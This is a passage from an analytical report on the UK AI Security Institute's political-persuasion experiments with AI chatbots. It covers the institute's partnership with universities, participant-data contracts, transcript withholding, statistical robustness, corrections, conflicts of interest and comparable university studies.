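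Cox and Barbrook-Johnson (2021) also address design, discussing political influence alongside tight budgets, unhelpful timetables and a lack of skills among the officials who commission evaluations. Several of these can limit a study's methods without anyone intending to change its result.

### How well the safeguards fit

Page (2013) identifies two forces that limit the effect of official pressure. Academics damage their careers if they appear to sell their conclusions, and many departments employ research managers who stand between the researchers and the officials responsible for a policy. Preregistration, which was rare in commissioned evaluations but is standard in the institute's persuasion experiments, can also limit this effect.

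These protections should work fairly well against attempts to change a result. A scholar with a secure post can refuse to sign a misleading paper, and readers can compare the published analysis with the registered plan. But not everyone in these studies had a secure post. Hackenburg was a doctoral student, and Tappin held an early-career fellowship during the *Science* study. The plans also varied in how much they covered. For the first petition experiment, the researchers registered only the main effects on the six outcomes. They added the comparison between opinions and actions later, and registered it in advance only for the second experiment.

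The protections are much weaker in the choice of research questions, where the survey found the largest differences. Researchers write an analysis plan after they have chosen a question, so preregistration cannot show which other questions they could have asked. A professor can turn down a project but cannot make the institute pay for a different one. The institute also has no exact equivalent of the research managers Page describes, because its researchers are themselves authors. These researchers may shield academics from ministers, but they share responsibility for the results.

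The government has less reason to interfere here than in an evaluation of its own policies, since the experiments test companies' products. Its interests also conflict, so it is not obvious which findings a minister would prefer. Evidence that AI is dangerous strengthens the case for funding the institute, but the government also wants AI to help the economy grow.

A team trying to please ministers would probably not have chosen to publish some of this work. In the petition experiments, the AI argued for real campaigns to let asylum seekers work, oppose facial recognition and scrap the two-child limit on benefits. The expert paper names nation states among the powerful actors that could use persuasive AI to increase their influence. By contrast, the institute's agenda for human influence mentions commercial and political manipulation but not the possibility of governments using these systems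 on their own citizens.

Academics can also influence what the government studies. In a comment below Page's article, one reader complained that academics often accept a department's questions and then use its money to pursue their own interests. The government may have paid here for research that Hackenburg and Tappin already wanted to do, which would be a milder case. That would ease the worry about political steering, but a small group of researchers who know each other well would still be choosing which questions get the largest samples.

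## Data statements and who can check the results

Preregistration lets readers compare a paper with its plan, but they also need the data to check the numbers. The conversations are the most useful data for checking these experiments but also the most sensitive, because participants explain their political views in them and may mention their jobs, families or health.

### What Prolific gives the institute

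Prolific, the panel company, holds participants' data first. DSIT published a redacted order form for its January 2025 contract with Prolific. In it, both expect to act as independent data controllers, meaning that each decides why and how it uses personal data and is responsible for those decisions. If Prolific handled participants' data on DSIT's behalf, the two would have to agree separate terms in advance.

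DSIT signed the contract because the institute was one of its directorates, as it stated in another contract notice. The order form mentions no university, so it does not show whether Oxford or the LSE is also a controller of the data.

Prolific may give the department participants' basic demographic details, their answers to screening questions and data on their performance. It labels these with a Prolific ID, a random string of letters and numbers, instead of a name. The department must not ask participants for direct identifiers, such as names, or try to identify them by other means. It can contact them only through Prolific's messaging system, and only about the study.

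The data are pseudonymous rather than anonymous, because Prolific can still match each participant's code to an account. The researchers need that link for follow-ups, and Hackenburg and colleagues relied on it to invite participants in the expert-persuader study back up to ten months later. But a code does not protect people who identify themselves, for example by telling a chatbot that they run the only pharmacy in a particular village. The contract recognises that study responses may contain personal data.

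A single line in the contract changes the standard intellectual property terms by deleting the second bullet point of clause 9.1, but the order form does not reproduce that clause. Standard government terms of this kind normally let the buyer use property the supplier already owned, such as software, so the deletion may simply protect Prolific's platform. The special terms do not specify who owns the participants' answers or the conversations. They redefine "Government Data" as material that relates to the government or is equally sensitive, which would not obviously include a participant's opinion on energy prices.

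These terms may not cover all the experiments. The contract began on 23 January 2025, after the *Science* team had started its first experiment. It is unclear whether the same protections apply under the larger contract of August 2025, because DSIT (2025) published a notice without the contract's text. Both contracts used the same purchasing agreement, which the Government Commercial Agency now runs, but the rules on Prolific IDs were special terms in the January order form. Crown Commercial Service's *RM3764.3 DPS core terms v2.1*, the standard terms of a similar agreement, let each buyer add or change terms in its own order. The department could have copied the January terms into the August contract, but they would not have carried over automatically.

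### Names and email addresses in the petition experiments

The petition experiments needed names and email addresses, which the January contract barred the department from collecting. Hackenburg and colleagues passed these details from a pop-up window in the study to the petition website without storing them. The researchers therefore knew that a participant had signed but not who that person was. As far as the paper reports, the petition website did not receive the conversation that preceded each signature.

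The first petition experiment took place in September 2025, when the January contract was still in force, though the August one may have covered the study. It is debatable whether passing on a name without keeping it counts as collecting it. But the design is consistent with the rule's apparent purpose, because the researchers kept no names that they could later match to conversations.

It also makes the main result harder to check. The researchers cannot now find out how many people gave a false name or an unused email address. A participant who wanted to please the researchers without hearing from the campaign might have done so, which would make signing less of a commitment than it appears. The campaign organisations could compare the number of signatures they received with the number in the study, but the paper's main text reports no such comparison.

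### What the three papers release

| | *Science* paper | Petition paper | Expert paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | "Aggregated" data needed to reproduce the results | "All code, data, and replication materials" | Data sufficient to reproduce all reported results |
| Analysis code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transcripts | Withheld | Not mentioned | 24 examples; the rest withheld |
| Reason for withholding transcripts | Privacy | None given | Institute policy |
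| Where the files are | GitHub and the Open Science Framework | GitHub | GitHub and Zenodo |

If the files Hackenburg and colleagues released for the *Science* study are enough to reproduce the results, they must contain a row for each person or conversation, without the text, although "aggregated" could suggest only group averages. Many of the analyses adjust for each person's first answer, which nobody can do with group averages alone.

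The petition paper's statement is the broadest and the hardest to interpret. "All data" probably refers to the numerical data, but read literally it includes the conversations, and the statement does not explicitly exclude transcripts. Including them would conflict with the policy cited in the expert paper two months later, and four of the five petition authors listed the institute as an affiliation.

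The expert paper is clearer. Hackenburg and colleagues state that the institute does not allow transcripts to be shared with third parties, because they often contain personal data and because anyone who had them together with the measured changes in opinion could use them to train persuasive models. The team did release measures it calculated from the transcripts, such as the number of claims.

The examples show what a conversation looked like, but they cover only 24 of the study's 18,978 conversations. Even if the researchers had picked them at random and none contained a particular fault, such as a model arguing for the wrong side, that fault could still affect up to about 12% of all conversations. A random sample of 24 would miss a fault that common about one time in twenty (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05).

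Researchers can edit or delete their repositories on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The repositories for the *Science* and expert papers are in Hackenburg's personal account. The expert paper also has a deposit on Zenodo, which keeps a fixed copy of each version, so readers can check whether the files have changed since the authors deposited them. The petition paper mentions only GitHub.

### What an outsider can recompute

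The main results do not depend on the text of the conversations. In the first three expert experiments, the researchers estimated persuasive effects with a statistical model of this form:

opinion after = opinion before + issue + group + number of earlier conversations + persuader + participant + random error

"Group" is the kind of persuader the participant met, and its estimated contribution relative to the control group is the persuasive effect. The persuader term accounts for some people being more persuasive than others, and the participant term accounts for the same participant giving several responses. Every item is a number or a code, so an outsider with the released data can rerun the model.

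Outsiders can also change the analysis, for example by keeping only each person's first conversation, leaving out one AI model or comparing the effects on people who began with different opinions. If the *Science* files identify the issues and positions, an outsider could also test whether the AI argued more effectively for left-wing or right-wing policies, a comparison missing from that paper's main text. Public data thus give outsiders some ability to study questions that a government body may prefer to avoid.

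Dropouts are harder to deal with. In the four expert experiments, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left after meeting their partner but before giving a final answer. In the first two, fewer people left the AI and control groups than the groups with human persuaders, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers therefore calculated Lee bounds by removing people from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups had lost the same share. Removing the most persuaded people gave the lowest plausible effect, and removing the least persuaded gave the highest. The AI's lead remained above zero in both cases. An outsider can repeat this only if the files include the number of people who left each group.

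The expert team had GPT-4 mark participants' written answers to an engagement test and excluded those who failed. Without the answers, outsiders cannot judge whether the marking was too strict. If everyone took the test before meeting a persuader, as in the *Science* study, strict marking would not favour the AI, but it would leave a sample more attentive than the public.

### What depends on the transcripts

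| Check | Possible without the transcripts? |
|---|---|
| Average persuasive effects | Yes |
| Comparisons between models, strategies and human persuaders | Yes |
| Relationship between the number of claims and persuasion in the expert study | Yes, by accepting the team's counts |
| Whether the team counted the claims correctly | No |
| Whether the claims were accurate | No, unless the files include the text of each claim |
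| Whether the AI followed its instructions | No |

Missing transcripts matter least for the petition study, because its main outcomes were ratings, signatures and gifts. The other two papers also try to explain why AI persuades and whether its claims are true, and those parts depend on automated analysis of the text.

Even counting claims takes judgement. "Rents rose by 9% last year, which pushed more families into temporary housing" could be one claim or two. A consistent rule could still bias the comparison, because the AI in the expert study wrote long, polished messages, while the debaters wrote short ones in a hurry. If the counting system was better at finding claims in polished prose, it would exaggerate the AI's lead in the number of claims, which Hackenburg and colleagues use to explain its lead in persuasion. The paper's main text does not report a human check of the counts for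 the two kinds of writing.

According to the expert paper's methods section, the system checked every message from a persuader. But when the researchers compared the debaters' claims before and after coaching, only 40 of the 43 debaters had fact-checked conversations from both occasions, and the main text does not explain why the other three did not. The released measures should at least show which conversations have no count.

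Accuracy is even harder to verify. In the *Science* study, professional fact-checkers' ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the AI's, but correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether they are equally high. If fact-checkers rated five claims at 35, 45, 60, 75 and 90 out of 100, and the AI gave each claim 10 points more, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Yet with the study's threshold of 50, the fact-checkers would count three claims as accurate and the AI would count four. The correlation therefore supports the study's comparisons of accuracy better than its overall figure of 81%.

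The transcripts would also help explain why GPT-4.5's accuracy under the information strategy rose from 56% in the second *Science* experiment to 72% in the third. An outsider could run the same fact-checking system on both sets of conversations and see whether the gap remained. The new figures might still differ from the originals because search results change and companies update or withdraw their models.

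Mistakes in the ratings could affect the conclusions as well as the percentages. In the expert study, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues take this to suggest that quantity matters whether or not the claims are true. That may be right, but a fact-checking system that was stricter with some models than with others could also produce such a gap. The study also found almost no link between a persuader's false claims and a participant's suspicion of lying, but random mistakes in the ratings would weaken any link that existed.

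### Are there good reasons to withhold the transcripts?

Privacy is a good reason not to put the complete conversations online. Software can remove names and places, but even a small error rate would be serious for the *Science* study, which produced more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. If the software missed an identifying detail in one of every 200, about 455 conversations could expose the people in them. The risk would be greater if the same file listed their age, gender and party.

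Participants' privacy is a weaker reason to withhold everything. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues released the raw data and the messages by GPT-4 and human experts for an earlier study of written messages, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models*. Those messages did not come from conversations with participants. In a conversation, an AI may repeat what someone has told it, so its messages still need checking for personal details. But a factual claim about rents or carbon emissions would rarely identify anyone on its own.

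The transcripts could be used to train persuasive models. The *Science* team trained a reward model on such conversations, and it made open models more persuasive, though it did little for commercial ones. Withholding the transcripts would mainly stop people with less money, because a government or large company could collect its own data. At the earlier estimate of £4 a session, the 56,283 conversations used for the reward model would cost up to about £225,000 before fees.

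Training a reward model requires data that link each conversation to the change in opinion that followed. The institute could publish a list of claims, with the model that made each one and its accuracy rating, but without the participants' codes or opinions. Outsiders could then check the ratings without getting the data that link conversations to opinions. They could not check whether the system had missed claims, because that requires the full messages. The data statements for the *Science* and expert papers do not mention the text of individual claims.

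### Controlled access

British researchers already use secure data rooms to study confidential health, tax and survey records. Approved researchers work with the records on a protected computer system and cannot copy them. Staff check the results before researchers take them away. The same arrangement could work for transcripts, with an extra rule against removing any model trained on them.

A secure system would be less convenient for checking facts, because the institute's method relies on an AI that searches the web and such systems normally block outside connections. Researchers could extract the claims inside the system, have staff confirm that they contain nothing personal, and then check them outside. Somebody would have to pay for this work, and the institute would have to change its policy or decide that supervised access does not count as sharing.

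The expert team has already done something similar on a small scale. As part of their coaching, 43 debaters could reread their own conversations alongside the measured change in each participant's opinion. This is the combination of text and outcomes that the institute's policy treats as risky. The debaters had taken part in those conversations, so giving them access was a smaller step than giving it to strangers, but the team still let people outside the institute see such data for a limited purpose.

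An independent check would not need the whole archive. Suppose outside fact-checkers examined one randomly chosen claim from each of 500 conversations. If 81% were accurate, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 500) ≈ 0.034

The margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to detect a serious problem with the overall figure. Checking each model or strategy separately would require more claims, but still a small share of the 466,769 in the *Science* study. The fact-checkers would not need to know who the participants were or whether they had changed their minds.

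Researchers can also release the conversations outright. *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) is the archive of a university-led study co-authored by David Rand, also a senior author of the *Science* paper. That team removed identifying details and made the conversations public, even though conspiracy theories can be at least as sensitive a subject as government policy. But the institute has a stronger reason for caution, because people may object more to a government holding and publishing their political conversations.

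### Whether university co-authors have access

The institute's policy forbids sharing transcripts with third parties, but the expert paper does not say whether co-authors employed only by a university count as third parties. Luke Hewitt, who listed only Stanford as his affiliation, probably handled conversations from the *Science* study, because he helped to train the models and some of that training used conversations with participants. In the expert study, Hewitt and Ben Tappin of the LSE advised on design and statistical methods, which they could have done without reading any transcripts. The published list of contributions therefore does not show that anyone outside the institute checked the text behind the claim counts.

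The papers and the published contract do not mention what happens when a researcher leaves the institute, and no other public source explains it. *IPR Guidance Note*, a British government guide, states that the Crown owns intellectual property that civil servants create in the course of their duties, and that such property can have more than one owner. The guide is little help with a researcher who also works for a university. In any case, owning the copyright in an analysis would not give someone the right to read participants' personal data, which depends on who controls the data and what the participants agreed to.

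A researcher who returned to the university full-time might keep access to the data if the university is also a data controller and has its own copy. If the only copy is on the institute's computers, the researcher would need the institute's permission to investigate an error in their own paper.

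## Corrections, outside reviews and who bears the risk to credibility

*Science* corrected the text of its 2025 persuasion study, which had described 76,977 responses from 42,357 people as 76,977 participants. The journal said the study's conclusions stood.

The accepted manuscript already contained the correct number. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote of "76,977 participants" in the main text, but explained in the supplementary material that these came from 42,357 individual Prolific accounts. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* still gave the number as "nearly 77,000 UK participants" in July 2026. The AI Security Institute had announced "over 76,000 participants". The same mistake appeared in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* and in the abstract that the LSE's online repository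 holds for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025).

The wrong word overstated the number of people in the study by 82%. It did not change the measured effects, which the researchers had calculated from responses. Hackenburg and colleagues give the two numbers separately in the abstracts of both 2026 persuasion papers.

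Luke Hewitt and Ben Tappin, two of the *Science* paper's authors, also co-wrote a 2024 article on political campaigns, which needed correcting. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* lists six corrections, none of which changes a conclusion. Five fix wrong numbers, and the right ones were already in the article's tables. The corrected figures are recalculated from data in a public archive, so readers can repeat the calculations.

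### When repeated participation matters

Repeat answers from one person add less information than answers from new people, so an analysis that treats them alike can make results look more precise than they are. If each person gives *m* responses, and the correlation between one person's responses is ρ, the standard error should be larger by a factor of:

√(1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

The *Science* study averaged 1.82 responses per person. If the correlation between one person's responses is 0.3, a value chosen only as an illustration, the margins of error should be about 12% wider, since √(1 + 0.82 × 0.3) ≈ 1.12.

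The full 12% correction applies to a simple average, such as the average opinion of everyone in the study, and to comparisons in which people get the same treatment every time. But the *Science* team assigned people at random in each experiment, so someone who tends to give high ratings could talk to a persuasive AI in one and join the control group in the next. Their high ratings would then raise the averages of both groups and largely cancel out when the groups are compared. For most of the study's comparisons, the real correction is therefore probably well below 12%.

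Hackenburg and colleagues describe no adjustment for repeated participants. They calculated standard errors that allow opinions to vary more in one group than in another, but assumed that every response was independent. They analysed each set of conversations separately, then averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If people could take part only once in each experiment, as the described methods suggest, no separate analysis includes the same person twice, and repeats matter only when the team combines experiments.

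The smallest combined effects are the easiest to overturn, so they are the best test of whether the conclusions stand.

| Finding | Effect (points) | Published 95% interval | Interval if 12% wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 | 0.20 to 0.66 |
| Reward model on commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 | 0.16 to 1.10 |

Both effects remain clearly above zero. The formula assumes that everyone gave the same number of responses. If some people gave one and others gave three, the 12% could rise to about 19%, but both intervals would still exclude zero. On this evidence, the journal was right that the conclusions stood.

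Wider margins of error would not solve every problem, because someone who has already argued with a persuasive AI may be warier the next time, or may have learned to finish the task quickly. The topic was nearly always new, though. The second and third experiments drew on 697 statements, so a person who took part in both had roughly a 1 in 700 chance of getting the same one twice.

Repetition matters more in the expert-persuader study, which had 2.7 conversations per person and only ten policy questions. With the same illustrative correlation, the formula gives margins up to 23% wider. Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the repetition in their statistical model.

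### What outside experts made of the *Science* study

Alongside the paper, *Science* published a commentary by the political scientist Lisa Argyle, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025). It also discussed the related study in *Nature*, which tested whether chatbots could change people's views of election candidates. Argyle concluded that AI is "very good, but likely not superhuman" at changing minds on the average political issue.

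The second half of that judgement was contradicted six months later, when Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had beaten every group of human persuaders they could recruit, including debating champions. The finding applies to typed conversations between strangers, and "superhuman" may be too strong a word for a lead of four to six points over the best human persuaders. But Hackenburg and colleagues directly tested what Argyle could only estimate from earlier research.

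The first half of the sentence, including its restriction to the average issue, has held up better. Argyle pointed out that opinions on less prominent policies are fairly easy to change, while party loyalty and voting intentions are not. In the *Nature* study, AI had smaller and less consistent effects on views of candidates than on views of issues. None of the institute's experiments tested views of candidates, so this objection to applying their results to elections remains unanswered.

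In the commentary, Argyle was most worried about false information. Argyle put the share of claims that were "likely misinformation" at 15% to 40%, depending on the model, and called political decisions based on invented facts a fundamental threat to democratic legitimacy. The AI Security Institute was more restrained. It stressed that its findings do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones, and suggested that a model might run out of reliable facts when it has to produce so many. David Rand, a senior author from Cornell, gave Scientific American the same explanation with fewer qualifications, saying the model "has to start grasping at straws". The study did not test this explanation, so the institute's more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

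Argyle was well qualified to review the work but not a complete outsider. The petition paper by Hackenburg and colleagues cites a 2025 article on AI and democracy that Argyle wrote with Summerfield, Hackenburg and many others. Argyle also had a scientific reason to disagree with them. The *Science* team had found conversation more persuasive than a written message, and Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that this "contrasts sharply" with smaller studies, citing one that Argyle had led. The commentary does not discuss this disagreement.

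Two computer scientists gave longer assessments in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo called both studies "very robust", and Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome called them methodologically strong. Their comments on the limits of the research differed.

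Gayo Avello objected that the *Science* study took place only in Britain, that its participants were paid, and that they had received an explanation and given consent, unlike voters in a real campaign. The authors consider comparisons between models or strategies more reliable than absolute effects. This is a reasonable answer to the point about payment, but it doesn't show that the results would be the same in another country.

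Quattrociocchi thought the experiments probably underestimated the effects, because in daily life people meet AI systems continuously, often inside products they trust, and may not realise that an AI wrote what they are reading. The authors are more concerned that few people may choose to talk politics with a chatbot at all. None of the persuasion experiments measured what happens when someone does so every week, so they don't settle the question.

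Paid participants may also tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that this is a poor explanation for effects that last for months. That is a good argument for the 1.9 points, out of the original 12.9, that remained at the follow-up, but a weaker one for the other 11. Some of those 11 points could have been politeness, although ordinary forgetting would produce the same pattern.

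Expert commentary can also introduce new mistakes. Gayo Avello told Science Media Centre Spain that both articles had found more inaccurate claims on behalf of right-wing candidates, but only the *Nature* study tested candidates. Argyle correctly attributed the finding to that study. Comments like these appear within hours or days of publication, and none of the experts quoted describes reanalysing the data, so the comments can help readers judge a study's design but can't confirm its numbers.

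Commenting on the result in Scientific American, Ethan Porter of George Washington University found it reassuring that facts can persuade people who start out with different beliefs. The philosopher Adina Roskies also found this encouraging but warned that people respond to apparent facts whether or not they are true. The later expert study supports her warning. In it, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that inaccurate claims left people feeling as well informed as accurate ones did.

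### Later criticism

Published criticism from other researchers came in 2026. The most specific is in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by three researchers at Yale. They made three objections to the *Science* study:

- Its newest models were GPT-4.5 and an early version of Grok-3, which better ones had since replaced.
- It did not compare AI with the political advertising that campaigns already use.
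- Its authors chose eight persuasion strategies in advance, so they could have missed others that the models used on their own.

The expert study addresses the objection about old models, since it included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It only partly addresses the second objection, because live human persuaders are a different comparison from a 30-second advertisement. The third objection still applies. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried prompts drawn at random from a set of 200, a wider range than eight, but they still supplied the prompts themselves.

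The Yale team also challenged one of the *Science* paper's main results. They used exactly the same instruction to provide information and found that it made some models more persuasive but GPT-4.1 less so. The petition experiments, which included GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, offer some support for the original finding. When the researchers combined all the models, the information instruction was again among the best ways of changing opinions, but the petition paper's main text does not give this comparison for each model. In the expert study's three opinion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same type of instruction to every AI, so the results cannot show whether a different type would have worked better for some models.

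*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, makes the broader criticism that earlier work is narrow. Most of that work concerned public policy and used participants in the United States and Britain. The institute's later persuasion experiments covered petitions and donations, but all the participants were still British.

These critics mostly questioned how far the *Science* paper's results apply to newer models, other countries and real campaigns. None found an error in its calculations. The field is also small, and the Yale researchers thank both Argyle and Rand for comments on their draft, so Rand, a senior author on the *Science* paper, helped its critics. That is normal and probably improved their paper, but it means that separate research teams can be less independent than they appear.

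The 2024 dispute over personalised messages was more formal, because the journal printed both the critics' letter and the reply. In the reply, Hackenburg and Margetts made a prediction that the *Science* study later tested and supported. Brief comments to journalists rarely lead to predictions that can be tested.

### Who loses if a finding fails

The correction of the number of participants probably did nobody much harm. A more serious failure would affect the partners differently. For example, if outside fact-checkers were allowed to examine the withheld transcripts and found that the automated system had marked many true claims as false, the study's warning that more persuasive AI tends to be less accurate might be much weaker, or wrong.

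The AI Security Institute would have an immediate problem, because its announcement used this finding to call for AI developers to prioritise accuracy and for safeguards to protect users and democratic processes. The institute also relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it needs them to believe that its tests are sound. A mistake that exaggerated the dangers of their products would give them a reason to cooperate less. The institute's budget might be safer, since ministers set it for a much wider programme of work.

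Oxford has less at stake in any single paper because it publishes so much research that one bad result would do its reputation little lasting damage. The same is true of the LSE, Stanford, MIT and Cornell. But Oxford presented the research as a joint study, named its own institute before the government's, and first quoted Hackenburg as a doctoral candidate at Oxford, so it could not easily describe a failure as the government's mistake. If a university decided to investigate, it might need the government institute's permission to see the transcripts.

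The risk is much more concentrated for the lead authors. Tappin and Hackenburg were both early in their careers when they led the *Science* study. Hackenburg also led the two later papers. Hackenburg and colleagues report that Hackenburg made all the figures for the expert study and wrote the first draft with some help. The *Science* and expert studies both relied on automated fact-checking, so a fault in that method could damage both. Summerfield, Margetts and Rand have long publication records in other areas and would recover more easily.

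This gives the lead authors a strong reason to be careful before they publish. After publication, it can discourage them from looking for errors, because the people best placed to find an error would also suffer most from it. Having a co-author independently repeat the main analysis from the raw data would reduce this risk, but the contribution lists do not mention anyone doing so.

*Science* has a reputation to protect and benefits from attention. Its publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, issued a press release by Walter Beckwith, *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, which described the findings as a "comprehensive empirical map" and called training and instructions the "dominant levers" of AI persuasion. The paper was more cautious, saying that the persuasive power of AI was "likely to stem more" from these methods than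 from model size or personalisation. After such strong promotion, a major correction would embarrass the journal, but ignoring a known error would damage its reputation more. The petition and expert papers first appeared as preprints, so no journal's reputation depended on them yet.

### Should the authors declare an interest?

A competing interest is anything, usually money or a job, that could bias a researcher or appear to. Each of the three persuasion papers includes a declaration that its authors have none, yet at least half of those authors list the institute as an affiliation.

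Journals generally ask authors to disclose financial and professional ties that readers might reasonably see as a source of bias. Authors have to judge which ties qualify, and many assume that the affiliation printed under their name already discloses their main job. On that view, the declarations are defensible. The researchers own no shares in a company that would profit from the results, and nothing suggests that their pay depends on what they find.

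Their employer does have an interest, however, because alarming results strengthen the case for funding the institute and its human influence team. Employees of a pharmaceutical company are normally expected to declare their jobs when they publish a trial of its drug. The same principle applies to the institute's staff, although their conflict is milder because the institute does not sell what it tests.

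The funding statements also make it hard to see that the government funder employed some of the authors. In the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues name only the department as the government funder, so a reader has to know that the institute was part of it to make the connection. Of the three papers, only the expert paper names the institute as a funder.

A disclosure that five authors hold posts at the AI Security Institute, which funded the study and has a policy interest in its results, would solve most of this problem. Disclosing whether the institute had paid any of the university authors or their departments would also help, since readers may take the absence of an institute affiliation, as in Tappin's case, as a sign of independence.

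Science Media Centre Spain asks the experts it quotes whether they have conflicts of interest and publishes their answers. Gayo Avello declared none, and Quattrociocchi had not replied. The institute could do the same for everyone who comments on its drafts, including officials.

### Would university co-authors make the public trust the results more?

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, found that most people trust scientists in most of the countries it covered. Respondents in most countries also wanted scientists to be more involved in society and policymaking. These findings are encouraging for a government body that employs scientists, but they do not show whether people trust a scientist at Oxford more than one who works for a ministry.

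A university's name may make a result more believable to someone who suspects the government of exaggerating a danger or of wanting to control what people read. But a reader who sees "Oxford" and later discovers that the lead author worked for the government may feel misled, and trust the study less than if the connection had been obvious from the start. Political views probably matter too, since supporters of the party in power may have fewer doubts about government research.

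None of the three persuasion papers reports a test of this, and it is possible that nobody has done one for the institute's research. The institute could show people the same short summary of the *Science* study and randomly vary whether it credited the work to Oxford, the institute or both. A fourth group could see both names along with a clear statement that the institute had paid for the work. Everyone would then rate their trust in the result from 0 to 100.

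With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a two-point difference would take about 1,570 people per group, or 6,280 in total. At £12 an hour, a three-minute survey would cost about £3,800 before fees, less than a thousand of the institute's usual conversations.

Even a clear result would only measure how much people trust the research, and people can trust a study too much. If Oxford's name raised trust by ten points, that would be good only if Oxford's researchers had also made the study more reliable, for example by checking the analysis or insisting on publishing an unwelcome finding.

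## Comparison with other ways of organising such studies

Universities funded by grants and companies testing their own products have studied similar questions without a government institute among the authors. Their studies help to show which features of the British experiments depend on the partnership, and whether other teams get similar results.

### University researchers and real elections

The closest equivalent is *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* study of views on election candidates. A Canadian research council and a Polish government exchange programme funded it, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, which lists MIT and Cornell as the organisations behind the work. Governments therefore helped pay for this study too, but through grants to academics.

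The team recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and about 500 people in Massachusetts, who discussed a vote on legalising psychedelic drugs. It added 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025. The total was roughly 6,450 people, about 15% as many as in the *Science* study.

In the American experiment, each person exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale when it discussed policy. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

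The AI was instructed to argue for a candidate and to make people who favoured the other candidate less likely to vote. Giving such instructions would be hard to reconcile with a British civil servant's duty of impartiality. An MIT committee judged the American experiment exempt from full ethical review. The researchers explained the study to everyone afterwards, and the candidate was chosen at random, so the experiment as a whole should not have favoured either side.

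The academics also moved quickly. After *Nature* invited them to revise the paper, they added Canada and Poland because both countries had upcoming elections and team members knew their politics. Canada voted on 28 April 2025, 11 days after two of the referees signed their first report.

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the authors' replies, so readers can see how criticism changed the paper. Two referees pointed out that the AI's politeness and use of facts were unsurprising, because the researchers had told it to be polite and factual. In the Polish experiment, the researchers therefore included a version with no instructions about how to persuade, and the AI used almost the same strategies. After another referee complained about the number of statistical comparisons, the researchers adjusted for this and removed a sentence about one difference that was no longer significant.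 *Science* does not normally publish such reports, so outsiders cannot tell what its referees asked the institute's team to change.

Lin and colleagues told the referees that they would publish their numerical data and analysis code but not the conversations or the chatbot software, because others could use them to build persuasive systems. The institute gives a similar reason for withholding its transcripts. Other researchers can request the *Nature* material but not the institute's transcripts, and Lin and colleagues said they would consider each request individually.

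The study's main weakness is that it measured the stated preferences of online volunteers, not their votes. The American result is also hard to interpret. The authors acknowledge that asking the AI both to win over opponents and to discourage them from voting may have produced a mixed message, which could be one reason the effect was smaller than in Canada and Poland.

### A large university study with charitable funding

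*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by three Yale researchers, reports two experiments from 2025 with 19,145 participants, 45% as many as in the *Science* study. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports a lot of work on the dangers of AI and so has its own interest in the subject, funded the research.

The Yale team compared chatbots with political advertising on the question of whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower university fees charged to a state's residents. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, about one and a half times the 13.5-point increase from a campaign-style video. Waldron describes the effect on likely Trump voters in the *Nature* study as roughly four times that of traditional advertisements, but that comparison relies on advertisements that other researchers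 tested in 2016 and 2020. The Yale comparison is more reliable because the same experiment included both, though it concerns a policy rather than a candidate.

Even the figure of one and a half times may overstate the chatbots' advantage. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven turns, which took about nine minutes in the *Science* study. The video probably changed more minds per minute of attention, which matters to a campaign if it is limited by how much attention it can get.

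The Yale experiments covered only two policies, compared with 707 in the *Science* study. The video about the minimum wage appeared as a blank page, so the researchers moved the people who should have seen it into the control group. They then estimated the video's effect from an earlier experiment, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. This was a reasonable repair, but it makes the minimum wage result less convincing than the immigration result. The team had registered both experiments in advance and published its full instructions to the models.

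Both university-led studies also examined political bias, which ministers have told the institute not to focus on. In the *Nature* study, chatbots made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates in all three countries. In the second Yale experiment, every model was more persuasive when arguing for the liberal side of a policy than for the conservative side. The Yale researchers caution that each person heard arguments against their existing view, so the liberal and conservative arguments were tested on different groups of people. Conservatives may have been easier to persuade on these two policies, or the models may have been better at making liberal arguments.

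David Rand was a senior author of both the *Nature* study and the *Science* paper, so reluctance on his part is unlikely to explain why the *Science* paper's main text does not compare left and right.

### Universities and a non-profit organisation

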